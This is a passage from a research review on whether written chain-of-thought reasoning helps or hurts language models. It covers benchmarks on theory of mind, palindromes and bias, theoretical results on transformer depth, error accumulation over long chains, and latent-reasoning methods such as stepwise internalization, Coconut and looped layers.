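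To check whether psychology is a good source of tasks on which reasoning lowers performance, they compared their results with those of Sprague and colleagues. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 comparisons from the 378 in Sprague's experiments. No sample had as large an average loss as their own 50 comparisons, and only 11 had as many losses, so the tasks they chose clearly produced more harm than usual. But the test overstates the certainty that other tasks from psychology would also produce losses, because the 50 comparisons come from only six tasks. Those 50 also include the comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o and the three results in which Llama often gave no answer.

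All of these models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. The results show that written reasoning can seriously worsen a capable model's performance, but they are poor evidence of how large the effect is in current models. More recent studies test newer models, mostly on other tasks.

### Reading other people's minds

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated nine models on three tests of this ability. HiToM uses stories with deceptive characters to test reasoning about beliefs within beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks the ball is, up to four levels deep. ToMATO has questions about the mental states of speakers in a conversation, and ToMBench covers a wider range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions.

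The table shows the percentage correct without and with reasoning. Each Qwen3 row compares one model with its reasoning mode off and on. The other rows compare two models from the same company, which differ in more than reasoning.

| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8 / 48.1 | 70.5 / 64.8 | 67.4 / 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6 / 68.0 | 73.2 / 71.4 | 75.4 / 77.5 |
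| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 / 54.9 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 76.3 / 80.1 |
| GPT-4o / o4-mini | 60.7 / 54.7 | 82.2 / 79.2 | 79.7 / 80.3 |
| GPT-4o / o3 | 60.7 / 74.7 | 82.2 / 81.7 | 79.7 / 81.8 |

Reasoning was associated with higher scores in every row on ToMBench and lower scores in every row on ToMATO, though many of the differences are small. On HiToM, it was associated with a 14-point gain in one row and a similar-sized loss in another. No general rule about reasoning and social understanding fits all three tests.

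Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning hurts performance. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. The setting made little difference on the other two tests. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in replies of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

Harder questions also produced longer replies, so length may be a sign of difficulty rather than a cause of error. The researchers limited replies to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, so some of the errors may be replies that were cut off before the model reached an answer. English text averages roughly four characters per token, which puts the limit at about 8,000 characters, close to the length at which R1's errors begin to accumulate.

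The same limit could help explain why shorter reasoning worked better. When the researchers capped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and then made it answer, it scored 70.6% on HiToM, well above its score in either ordinary mode. Stopping early might have kept the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, or it might just have ensured that the model gave an answer that could be scored.

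A modest amount of written reasoning improved scores on the same test, HiToM. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step raised its score from 66.5% to 72.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B improved from 52.5% to 64.7% when given the same request. Written reasoning in itself is therefore unlikely to explain the losses on HiToM.

### Predicting how someone will respond to an argument

*PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) tested social understanding differently, using 200 real discussions from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. A model read the opinion and one reply, then predicted the poster's belief, emotion and intention in the next message. In a separate task, it judged which of two replies had persuaded the poster.

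The researchers tested three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model with its reasoning mode off and on. The table gives the percentage correct with reasoning off, then on.

| Model size | Belief | Emotion | Intention | More persuasive reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 66.0 / 63.5 | 25.3 / 25.0 | 60.8 / 60.5 | 64.0 / 66.5 |
| 35B | 71.8 / 69.8 | 35.8 / 41.3 | 73.8 / 66.5 | 75.0 / 73.0 |
| 397B | 80.5 / 79.0 | 41.0 / 48.8 | 75.0 / 74.5 | 76.0 / 73.0 |

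Reasoning lowered belief scores at every model size, but only by 1.5 to 2.5 points. It also lowered intention scores, by more than 7 points in the 35B model and by half a point or less in the others. But it raised emotion scores in the two larger models, by 5.5 and nearly 8 points.

Most of these differences are too small to interpret individually. Each mental-state score comes from 400 questions, so if the answers in the two modes were independent, a difference would need to be about 6 or 7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. In the table, only the 35B model's loss on intention and the 397B model's gain on emotion are that large. Comparing the modes question by question could detect smaller effects. Belief scores fell at all three model sizes, which may mean that reasoning in text slightly hurts performance on belief questions, but the three results are not independent because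 they come from different sizes of one model answering the same questions.

Some of the gain on emotion may reflect better guesses about how another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would label a feeling. Gemini wrote the correct answers after reading the poster's next message, and when three people checked a sample, they agreed less often about emotion than about belief or intention.

### Palindromes and trick questions

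People can check whether a word is a palindrome by comparing its letters from both ends. A language model has more trouble because it receives tokens, which often contain several letters. Writing the letters out sometimes helps.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B on 800 words and random strings, half of them palindromes. Reasoning raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt contained no solved examples, but lowered it from 89.9% to 81.9% with one example and from 95.2% to 88.6% with four.

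The loss with four examples is unlikely to be due to chance, and the scoring program could read every reply, so formatting errors don't explain it. Nearly all of the loss came from real palindromes, which the model recognized 90.8% of the time without reasoning and 77.3% with it. It rejected almost every other string in both modes, so the main effect of reasoning was to make it answer "no" too often. The same model did better with reasoning when the prompt contained no examples, so the loss depends on the combination of task and prompt and doesn't show that the model can't reason about palindromes.

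The same study found almost no difference between the modes for Gemma 4, a Google model, on four tasks where it was already nearly perfect. DeepSeek-R1's 32B version seemed to gain a great deal on some tasks, but it still reasons in its "non-thinking" setting, which only changes how the test records the reasoning, so that comparison cannot show a benefit.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions that are meant to be easy for people but have a tempting wrong answer. In one, your boat needs fixing, the repair dock is 100 metres along the shore, and you have to choose whether to walk or sail there. The answer is to sail, because the boat has to get there too.

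Extended reasoning raised overall scores slightly, from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The changes on individual question types were much larger. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics and 13.3 on questions with negations or exceptions. Claude lost 20 points on questions that depend on exactly what a phrase covers. On questions about what people mean in social situations, the two models gained 26.7 and 33.3 points.

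These swings rest on very few answers. Each category has five questions. Tang reports asking each question ten times, which would give 50 answers per category and scores that move in steps of 2 points. But a change of 26.7 points is impossible in steps of 2. It matches four answers out of 15, which implies three attempts at each question, as does Tang's total of 300 responses per model. GPT-5.4's worst loss therefore amounts to four more wrong answers, spread over at most five questions. Tang calls the pattern an "overthinking paradox", but there are too few answers to determine which kinds of question reasoning harms.

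Tang's comparison also differs from those in Liu's study because Tang didn't tell the models to reply with only an answer. Even without extended reasoning, they could write an explanation before answering. The results therefore show the effect of additional reasoning, not what would happen if a model wrote none.

### When a weaker association is an improvement

In the letter-string task, a model learns patterns from examples and is less accurate when it reasons. Models also learn patterns from their training text that developers would prefer them not to use, such as associating men with careers and women with families. If reasoning weakens learned associations in general, it should weaken these too.

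*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tested this with a word-sorting task modelled on a psychological test of unconscious bias. In one version, the model labels each word in a list of career and family words with either a man's name or a woman's name. Its score is the share of career words given the man's name plus the share of family words given the woman's name, minus 1. Scores range from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time and 0 means it divided the names evenly. A model that gave six of seven career words to "Ben" and five of seven family words to "Julia" would score 6/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.57.

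The researchers ran the task 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Claude's score fell by more than two-thirds. GPT's score fell by a similar amount, but that comparison used two different models. Gemini's and Llama's scores did not change significantly, so the effect depends heavily on the model. Llama had to be prompted to reason, whereas the other models used built-in reasoning.

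Apsel and Jones then tested associations that have nothing to do with social groups. The verb "cause" has a neutral meaning, but people mostly use it with bad things, such as damage or illness, while "restore" usually appears with good things, such as peace or health. Models tend to pair verbs like "cause" with unpleasant words and verbs like "restore" with pleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly weaken this tendency in any model, and the tendency was slightly stronger with reasoning in Claude and the GPT pair.

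This is evidence against the idea that reasoning weakens learned associations in general, and so against the idea that the fall in bias and the loss on letter strings are the same effect. Apsel and Jones think it more likely that reasoning leads the model to apply values that developers trained into it. Developers train models to avoid stereotypes about race and gender, but not to avoid linking "cause" with damage. This explanation is plausible, but it is still a guess because the researchers didn't check whether the models' reasoning mentioned fairness.

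Whether a weaker association counts as worse performance depends on what the user wants. A user who asks which names American newspapers most often print near the word "engineer" needs the model to report the association accurately, while one who asks it to sort job applications needs it to leave the association out. The word-sorting task has no correct answers, and a lower score is better only because the task's designers reasonably regard stereotyping as a fault.

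Claude still has the stereotypes, since it produces them again when its reasoning is off. Reasoning changed whether it acted on them in this task, but Apsel and Jones warn that the bias could still appear in other tasks. They also cite earlier studies in which reasoning made models more biased on some direct measures of prejudice.

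## Why can written reasoning help one task and harm another?

Written reasoning helps when a task needs more steps in a row than a model can carry out in one forward pass. It does harm when the model would have answered well in a single pass but the text leads it to a worse answer. The evidence for the benefit is strong because both mathematical proofs and experiments that remove the text support it. The evidence for the harm is weaker because researchers have proposed several mechanisms, but few experiments isolate any of them.

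### What written steps add

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve have rooms 1 to 5, in that order. Ann and Ben swap rooms, then Ben and Cal, then Ann and Cal. The first swap puts Ann in room 2 and Ben in room 1. The second puts Ben in room 3 and Cal in room 1, and the third returns Ann to room 1 and puts Cal in room 2. If the last two swaps had happened in the opposite order, Ann would have ended up in room 3, so counting how often each person moved isn't enough to work out who is in which room.

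A model that writes out the rooms after every swap only has to apply one swap to its latest line, while one that answers directly has to combine the whole list in a single pass. Some long lists are easy even without written steps. For example, whether a lamp is on after many presses of its switch depends only on whether the number of presses is odd, and a model can count the presses in parallel.

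Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much a transformer gains from writing steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

| Written steps | For 1,000 swaps | What a transformer can then compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only what a circuit of fixed depth can compute |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Little more |
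| Linear | About 1,000 | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can compute |
| Polynomial | 1,000², 1,000³ and so on | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others |

Five people can occupy five rooms in 120 ways, so a machine with 120 states can follow the swaps.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a related result about computations represented as networks of simple logic gates. A model can reproduce any network of T gates by writing T tokens. It works out one gate per token and reads earlier tokens to get the inputs. A row of dots contains no intermediate results for the model to build on, which would explain why dots didn't help in the experiment by Wei and colleagues.

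In these proofs, the claim that direct answering must fail rests on a standard but unproved conjecture in complexity theory. The claim applies only to inputs that are long enough, and it doesn't give the length at which a particular model will fail. The proofs show that suitable settings of a model's weights exist, but not that training will find them.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items and measured how many they could combine in one pass. Without written steps, a two-layer model could follow about 8 rearrangements, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110. Each model could follow more rearrangements than it had layers, probably because a pass can combine several neighbouring rearrangements at once and then combine the results. Models that had learned to write the running result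 were right at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished text with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, which is chance.

Ordinary language models can fail much sooner. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B to combine two rearrangements of five items. It was right 3% of the time without visible reasoning and 96% of the time when it wrote out steps. Lee reports that, without visible reasoning, Qwen usually copied the latest rearrangement as its answer. A lack of layers can't explain the failure, since a two-layer model can learn to follow eight rearrangements. A model may have enough layers for a task and still not have learned to do it in one pass.

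In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how models internally track things that move or disappear. The models gathered the relevant facts in parallel at the last token instead of updating the situation after each change. They marked removed items with a fragile internal tag, which led to predictable mistakes.

Written steps matter outside such puzzles too. When He and colleagues replaced the reasoning of four open models with filler, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 points. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by less than 5 points. But the shuffled text still contained a sentence that stated the answer, so the order may still have mattered while the model was writing.

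Written steps can also help by dividing an unfamiliar problem into familiar parts, a benefit separate from added depth. Russin, Kim and colleagues, in *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, trained small transformers on analogies between symbols from two groups. When almost no training analogies mixed the groups, the models did badly on mixed analogies. They did well when they wrote down the relation between the first two symbols before applying it to the third, since each step was familiar.

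### Words hold less than internal states

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits of information, because 2 to the power of 16.6 is about 100,000. The internal state that produces the token is far larger. Llama-3.3-70B represents each token at each layer with 8,192 numbers, according to the dimensions in *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). At 16 bits per number, that is 131,072 bits of storage, though a model can't use all of it reliably.

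An arrangement in the room-swap task can be described briefly, since 6.9 bits are enough to identify one of 120 possibilities. Identifying an arrangement of 16 items takes 44.3 bits, or at least three tokens. A face, or the general look of 15 letter strings, may have no short description.

However, Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer can also attend to all its earlier internal states at each step, so later tokens can draw on details that the model never wrote down. The narrowness of text as a channel matters most when a finished result needs further work, because only text can carry that result back to the bottom layer.

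Written reasoning could reduce accuracy if the model relied on its own description and neglected the original input. The face-matching results from Liu and colleagues don't support this explanation well, because GPT-4o lost more accuracy when the faces were easier to tell apart in words, when the loss should have been smaller.

### Long chains collect errors

If each of 50 steps is 99% reliable and any error spoils the answer, all 50 succeed only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). At 99.9% reliability, they succeed about 95% of the time. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the model never corrects a mistake.

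In some tasks, a single error can make every later result wrong. Lee also built a system in which a small model reads each rearrangement and a separate program combines them. In one run, the model misread event 278 of 43,687, and the recorded arrangement was wrong for the rest of the run.

A model that writes out its reasoning can go back and check it, which is called reflection, but researchers disagree about how much this helps. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, review studies in which reflection prevented reasoning from collapsing and others in which it rarely improved the result. They conclude that reflection mostly confirms the answer a model already has.

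Even so, the best current models evidently leave very few errors uncorrected. Lee gave ten models lists of 1,000 room swaps, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each got all five lists right by reasoning alone. A model that got each swap right 99% of the time would finish one such list without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts. Five of the other models solved at most one list.

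Accumulating errors can explain why a long chain of reasoning does worse than a short one. They can explain why a model does worse with written reasoning than with a direct answer only if the model can already do the task fairly well in a single pass, as GPT-4o could with the letter strings. In that case, writing replaces one good judgement with a series of statements, any of which may be false. GPT-4o, for example, wrongly stated that all the example strings had seven letters.

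### Rules that leave out exceptions

A general rule is easier to put into a sentence than a collection of exceptions. "Vehicles for cold climates belong in class A" is shorter than a list of ten number plates with their classes, and it looks more like an explanation. That could be why reasoning slowed models down in Liu and colleagues' vehicle task, just as explaining had slowed people down in a similar task.

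The evidence that writing out reasoning biases models toward rules is weak. It comes mainly from this one task, and reasoning also hurt GPT-4o in the variant where a perfect rule existed. Writing also does not prevent a model from learning exceptions, since the harm disappeared once the prompt directed GPT-4o to the number plates.

### Settling early and failing to stop

A model reads its own text as input for each new token, so an early wrong statement can influence everything after it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models committed too firmly to wrong intermediate steps. This is consistent with the finding that reflection mostly confirms existing answers.

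But models that reason at length don't usually state an answer at the start and then defend it. He et al. cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning at different points on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The answer had appeared in the first quarter of the text for 16% of problems, and in the first three-quarters for 68%. These figures don't measure when a model commits to an approach, which may be much earlier.

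Models can also reach a right answer and then abandon it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) compares complete reasoning chains with an ideal strategy that stops each chain as soon as its answer would be correct. The ideal strategy scored higher, so some right answers turned into wrong ones. But using it requires already knowing the answers, and by design it can never do worse than letting the model finish. It would also help a model that wavered at random between two answers.

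Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, studied words such as "wait" and "however" in a small reasoning model's solutions to mathematics problems. Wrong solutions contained twice as many of these words as right ones. Hard problems could cause both the hesitation and the errors, so the researchers also suppressed the words. Accuracy hardly changed, but solutions became about 1,000 tokens shorter. Inserting a single "wait" made the model about 100 times more likely to write the word again within the next 20 tokens, which suggests that one hesitation can lead to more.

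Written reasoning might also lead a model to skip an action it needs to take, such as looking something up. A drop in the number of actions doesn't prove this. Żywot and colleagues had one model plan a task and assign parts of it to other models that could search the web, run code or read files. When the planner reasoned first, the average number of tool calls fell from 2.7 to 1.1, but accuracy on GAIA, a test of tasks that need tools, rose from 12.7% to 23.0%. When only the other models reasoned, accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points on three tests and fell by a point or less on two.

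### Why accuracy can rise and then fall with length

If written steps add computation but also add chances to fail, accuracy should rise with length at first and later fall. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, call this an inverted U. In a simplified version of their theory, leaving out a constant, the accuracy of a chain with N steps is:

accuracy = [(1 − s) × (1 − e/N)]ᴺ

Here *s* is the chance of setting up the wrong sub-problem at any step, and *e* is the chance of a calculation error if the model does everything in one step. If *s* is 2% and *e* is 80%, accuracy is about 20% with one step, 38% with four and 27% with 24. Splitting the work makes each calculation easier, but every extra step is another chance to set up the wrong sub-problem.

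Wu and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length by training small transformers to add up lists of numbers, with some solutions covering more additions per step than others. For sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with five steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Because the sums were equally long, this is good evidence that longer reasoning can itself reduce accuracy.

The evidence from ordinary language models is harder to interpret because researchers have less control over solution length. Wu and colleagues collected 60 solutions to each of 30 competition problems from each model. For the largest model, the longest solutions scored as much as 40 points below those of the best length. But the researchers chose the best length from the same scores, which exaggerates the gap because, with so few problems, some lengths will do well by luck.

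*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares different attempts at the same question. On mathematics tests, the shortest attempts usually scored above randomly chosen ones, by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points. Across all the tests, the longest scored 5.4 to 18.8 points below random ones. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain these gaps, but an attempt may grow long because it has already gone wrong and the model is trying to correct it. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) gives some support to this explanation. When researchers trained models to prefer shorter answers, most of the reduction in length came from incorrect answers, which had been much longer to begin with.

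The curve is common but not universal. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports a best length across a variety of models and tasks, mostly logic or state-tracking problems. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports no clear best length on the hardest AIME problems, although longer reasoning could still lower accuracy there. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) derives a best length differently, by balancing chains too short to fit a task against chains so long that the model overfits its training data. Since different theories predict a peak, finding one doesn't show which theory is right.

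### Step errors or limited attention?

In the simple formula from Wu and colleagues, every step of a given chain is equally likely to fail. Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that later steps are less reliable, because the model spreads its attention over more and more text and loses track of the current state. They estimate that GPT-4o's error rate starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step.

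One study tested twelve models on puzzles that involve reordering a list by swapping neighbouring items. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30. If the error rate per swap were constant, it would have solved about 47% of the 30-swap puzzles (0.78³), so accuracy fell faster than a constant rate predicts. But the model had to find the swaps itself, and finding 30 is harder than finding 10, so the extra drop may come from the search rather than from fading attention.

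Guo and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 ideal solutions. They reasoned that this should help a lot if the model had merely been dividing the work badly, but accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. When models could use an exact solver instead, accuracy on the harder puzzles rose from 17–42% to 76–94%. Neither result is conclusive, because one small model might fail to learn from 5,000 examples for many reasons, and a solver takes over the search as well as the tracking.

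The researchers' direct evidence about attention is modest. The spreading of attention they measured would produce only about 11% of the growth in errors that their theory requires. They attribute the rest to a change they didn't measure, and they accept that both causes probably contribute.

Guo and colleagues estimated error rates from overall accuracy. A better test would keep every step equally hard and count how often a model fails at step 10, 50 or 200 when all its earlier steps were right. Room swaps would suit this test because the model is told each swap and doesn't have to work it out. Lee's results show that the best current models can follow 1,000 swaps, whereas the models in the puzzle study fell below 50% accuracy at between 19 and 31 moves. If the newer models have a limit on tracking alone, it must therefore be far beyond 31 steps.

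### Which mechanisms do people share?

Several of the proposed mechanisms resemble accounts of human performance, though some of the resemblances are loose.

| Mechanism in models | Closest human account | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A token holds less than an internal state | People perceive more of a face or a wine than they can describe | The model still has the original in front of it; people rely on memory |
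| Errors build up over many written steps | Attention divides a routine into units, with joins that can fail | Writing adds steps to a model's work without dividing an existing routine |
| Text favours general rules | Explaining leads people to overlook exceptions | People explained after feedback; models reasoned before guessing |
| Early statements steer later ones | Witnesses rely on their own description of a face | Many studies found no link between the quality of a description and recognition |
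| Long text spreads attention thinly | Worry takes up working memory | The text is part of the model's work on the task; worry isn't |

The rule-over-exceptions tendency is the closest match between humans and models, because the task, the mistake and the proposed cause are all similar. The poor fit between words and stimulus could in principle affect models too, since a model has to compress a rich internal state into a few tokens. But the evidence for this problem is stronger in humans. Melcher and Schooler correctly predicted which wine drinkers would do worse after describing a wine, whereas the models' results on faces went against the prediction.

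The mechanisms that sport psychologists study most have no clear counterpart in language models. Paying attention to the movement may break up a golfer's routine, but a forward pass runs through all its layers whether or not the model is writing out its reasoning. Hu and colleagues report that even reasoning training leaves the effective depth of each pass about the same, and that the gains come from longer text. Writing out the reasoning doesn't break up the pass, though it can still override the answer a single pass would have produced.

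The human problem with timing doesn't apply to models either. A batter misses if part of the swing is slightly late, but a token has the same effect on the model's next pass however long it took to produce. The studies of written reasoning also found worse performance without raising the stakes or giving the model an audience, so they offer no parallel to anxiety or self-consciousness.

People and models are more alike in why steps help them. Russin and colleagues gave people word puzzles in which misleading similarities between words suggested the wrong pairs. These similarities could make people do worse, and people switched more often between possible pairings when the similarities were strong. Working through one possibility at a time may keep the others from interfering, and the researchers think this could also partly explain why steps help models.

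Words play different roles for people and models. People who think aloud do about as well as people who stay silent, apparently because they are reporting thoughts they would have had anyway. A model that has to follow a long series of swaps does no better than chance when researchers erase its written reasoning, because that text holds the intermediate results.

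## Do more capable models still need to write out their steps?

More capable models seem to need fewer written steps, but they still solve most hard problems better when they write some. Researchers have trained a very small model to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out any steps. The same training lowers accuracy on school mathematics problems, where the steps differ from one question to the next. Only a few small experiments address whether written steps can hinder a model that has learned to do without them, the way paying attention to their feet hindered experienced footballers.

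### Removing the steps during training

According to *Learning through Internalization* (2026), people learn a hard skill in stages. They learn the parts explicitly, combine them, and finally internalize the whole so that they can do it faster. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, imitated the last stage in language models with a method called *stepwise internalization*. They first trained a model to write out all its steps before the answer. Then they deleted the steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, and kept training the model to write what was left and then the answer.

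For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. The model writes numbers backwards, which makes the digits easier to predict, so its full working is "8 4 + 0 6 3" and its answer is "8 0 4". The first stage of deletion removes the 8, so the model has to begin with the 4. After six stages no working remains, and the model must give the answer straight after the question. It still needs the partial results, or some substitute, but now has to compute them internally.

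The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three ways of training each model. GPT-2 Small, the model used in the multiplication tests, has only 12 layers.

| Task and model | Never saw any steps | Steps removed gradually | Writes its steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 29 | 100 | 100 |
| 5-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 1 | 95 | 100 |
| 7-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0 | 95 | 100 |
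| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 35 | 44 |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 |

Writing out the steps of a nine-digit multiplication takes 246 tokens. GPT-2 Small was almost as accurate without writing them out, and 11 times faster. Its twelve layers can replace so much text partly because the partial products in long multiplication don't depend on one another, so the model can compute many of them in parallel.

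Results were much weaker on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Every model's accuracy fell by at least 9 points when it stopped writing out its steps, and Phi-3's fell by 43. Phi-3 was the most accurate of the four with written steps, but after the gradual training it scored only 3 points higher than it did when trained without any steps. In this small set of models, higher accuracy with written steps did not mean that a model internalized more of them.

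The method is also fragile. On 11-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small never learned to answer without written working, although with part of the working removed it got more than 70% of answers right at four times the usual speed. Of two training runs on nine-digit numbers that differed only in their random starting point, one succeeded and the other failed. Deleting 16 tokens per pass through the training data instead of 8 prevented the model from learning at all. Deleting from the end of the working instead of the beginning worked much less well, perhaps because early steps are easier to spread across the tokens of the question.

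An internalized model is fast and accurate but no longer writes out its steps, much like Anderson, who could dial some telephone numbers but not recall them. Anderson lost the ability to recall the numbers through practice alone, whereas Deng and colleagues had to delete the model's written steps because they had trained it to produce them and it would otherwise have continued.

### Stronger models and shorter chains

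A model trained with rewards only for right answers can drop steps on its own. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on programming problems, and its replies became shorter as its accuracy rose. They repeated the experiment with a small transformer that added up lists of numbers and had learned to write solutions of several lengths. Reinforcement learning moved it towards five-step solutions, which were the most accurate.

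They also measured how the best number of steps changes with model size. On hard competition problems, the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested (1.5 billion parameters) did best with 14 steps, and the largest (72 billion) with 4. Among the small transformers, those with more layers did best with fewer steps. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* derives the same trend from a different theory, in which larger models represent more of a task internally and so have less to write out.

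The Qwen result comes from 30 questions per model and a single model family. Wu and colleagues also counted steps rather than words, so the largest model may have put more work into each step. That would resemble composition, in which one rule comes to dial two digits, and would not mean that the model had stopped reasoning in text.

By contrast, DeepSeek's model wrote much longer chains as its accuracy rose. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' theory if the model's chains were too short for the problems at first, because training should then lengthen them to the best length. Wu and colleagues also found that harder problems need longer chains, at least for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A developer who keeps giving stronger models harder problems might therefore never see the chains shrink.

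*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* suggests that the best length depends on how accuracy is measured. Several models were trained to write chains of different lengths, and their accuracy on mathematics and programming was highest at a middle length. But when a model answered the same question many times, its most common answer was right more often as the chains got longer, even where the accuracy of single attempts levelled off or fell.

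### How much can a model do without writing?

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025 that Anthropic has since replaced, solved about 45% of roughly 900 fairly easy mathematics competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and about 91% when it could reason in writing first. So a capable model can solve many such problems without writing out its steps, but writing them out still roughly doubled its score.

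Meaningless extra tokens also helped a little. With the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer, Opus 4.5 solved 51% of the problems, and repeating the problem several times produced the same gain. The gain stayed about the same when the prompt described the numbers as space in which to forget the problem, which suggests that the extra text wasn't simply acting as a hint to try harder. By contrast, Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that a row of dots didn't help the models of the time. Extra tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, but they don't increase the number of sequential steps it can complete before answering.

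This ability is uneven. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B, a newer but smaller model, nearly always failed Lee's test of combining two rearrangements of five items. Most people would consider that easier than a competition problem, so how hard a task seems to a person is a poor guide to whether a model can do it in one pass.

### Feeding internal states back as input

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without turning its intermediate results into tokens. Coconut feeds the numbers from the top layer after the last token of input straight back in as the next input, called a *continuous thought*. After a fixed number of continuous thoughts, a special marker switches the model back to ordinary text and it writes the answer. This gives the model more steps in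 a row without reducing each one to a single token.

The model learns to do this in much the same way that Deng's models learned to multiply. It starts with full written solutions, and at each stage one or two continuous thoughts replace another written step. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. Each fact in a puzzle links one category to another, and the model has to find the path of links that answers the question among many dead ends. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

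| How the model learned and answered | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw any steps | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Writes its steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Continuous thoughts (Coconut) | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same gradual training, but with no thoughts in place of the steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Stepwise internalization | 30.0 | 98.2 |

On ProsQA, the model that wrote its steps often chose a wrong path and then completed it with a link that did not exist. Hao and colleagues argue that a continuous thought avoids this by keeping several paths open. When they made the model start writing after one thought in one puzzle, the most probable next category had a probability of only 33%. After two thoughts, a category on a different path had a probability of 87%.

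This is good evidence that the model had not committed itself early, but most of the gain on ProsQA came from the training schedule. A model that went through the same gradual training without continuous thoughts scored 95.5%, only 1.5 points lower. Hao and colleagues accept that a lack of computation may not be what limits models on such puzzles. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts added 12.5 points, but the model still scored well below one that wrote out its reasoning.

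Coconut also depends on text for its training. A version trained on continuous thoughts from the start, without the gradual stages, scored 14.4% on GSM8K, no better than a model trained without any reasoning steps.

### Running the same layers again

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model that gains depth by looping through some of its layers. It has eight layers. The first two convert the text into internal numbers. The middle four run repeatedly, each time receiving both the converted text and their own previous output. The last two turn the final result into a probability for each possible next token. With 32 loops, the numbers pass through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers before the model produces a token. The number of loops varied at random during training, so a user can choose how many to run.

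Extra loops helped most on tasks that need several steps. With eight loops, Huginn nearly reached its best score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage. On GSM8K, its score rose from 0% with one loop to 35% with 32, or 42% under more lenient scoring.

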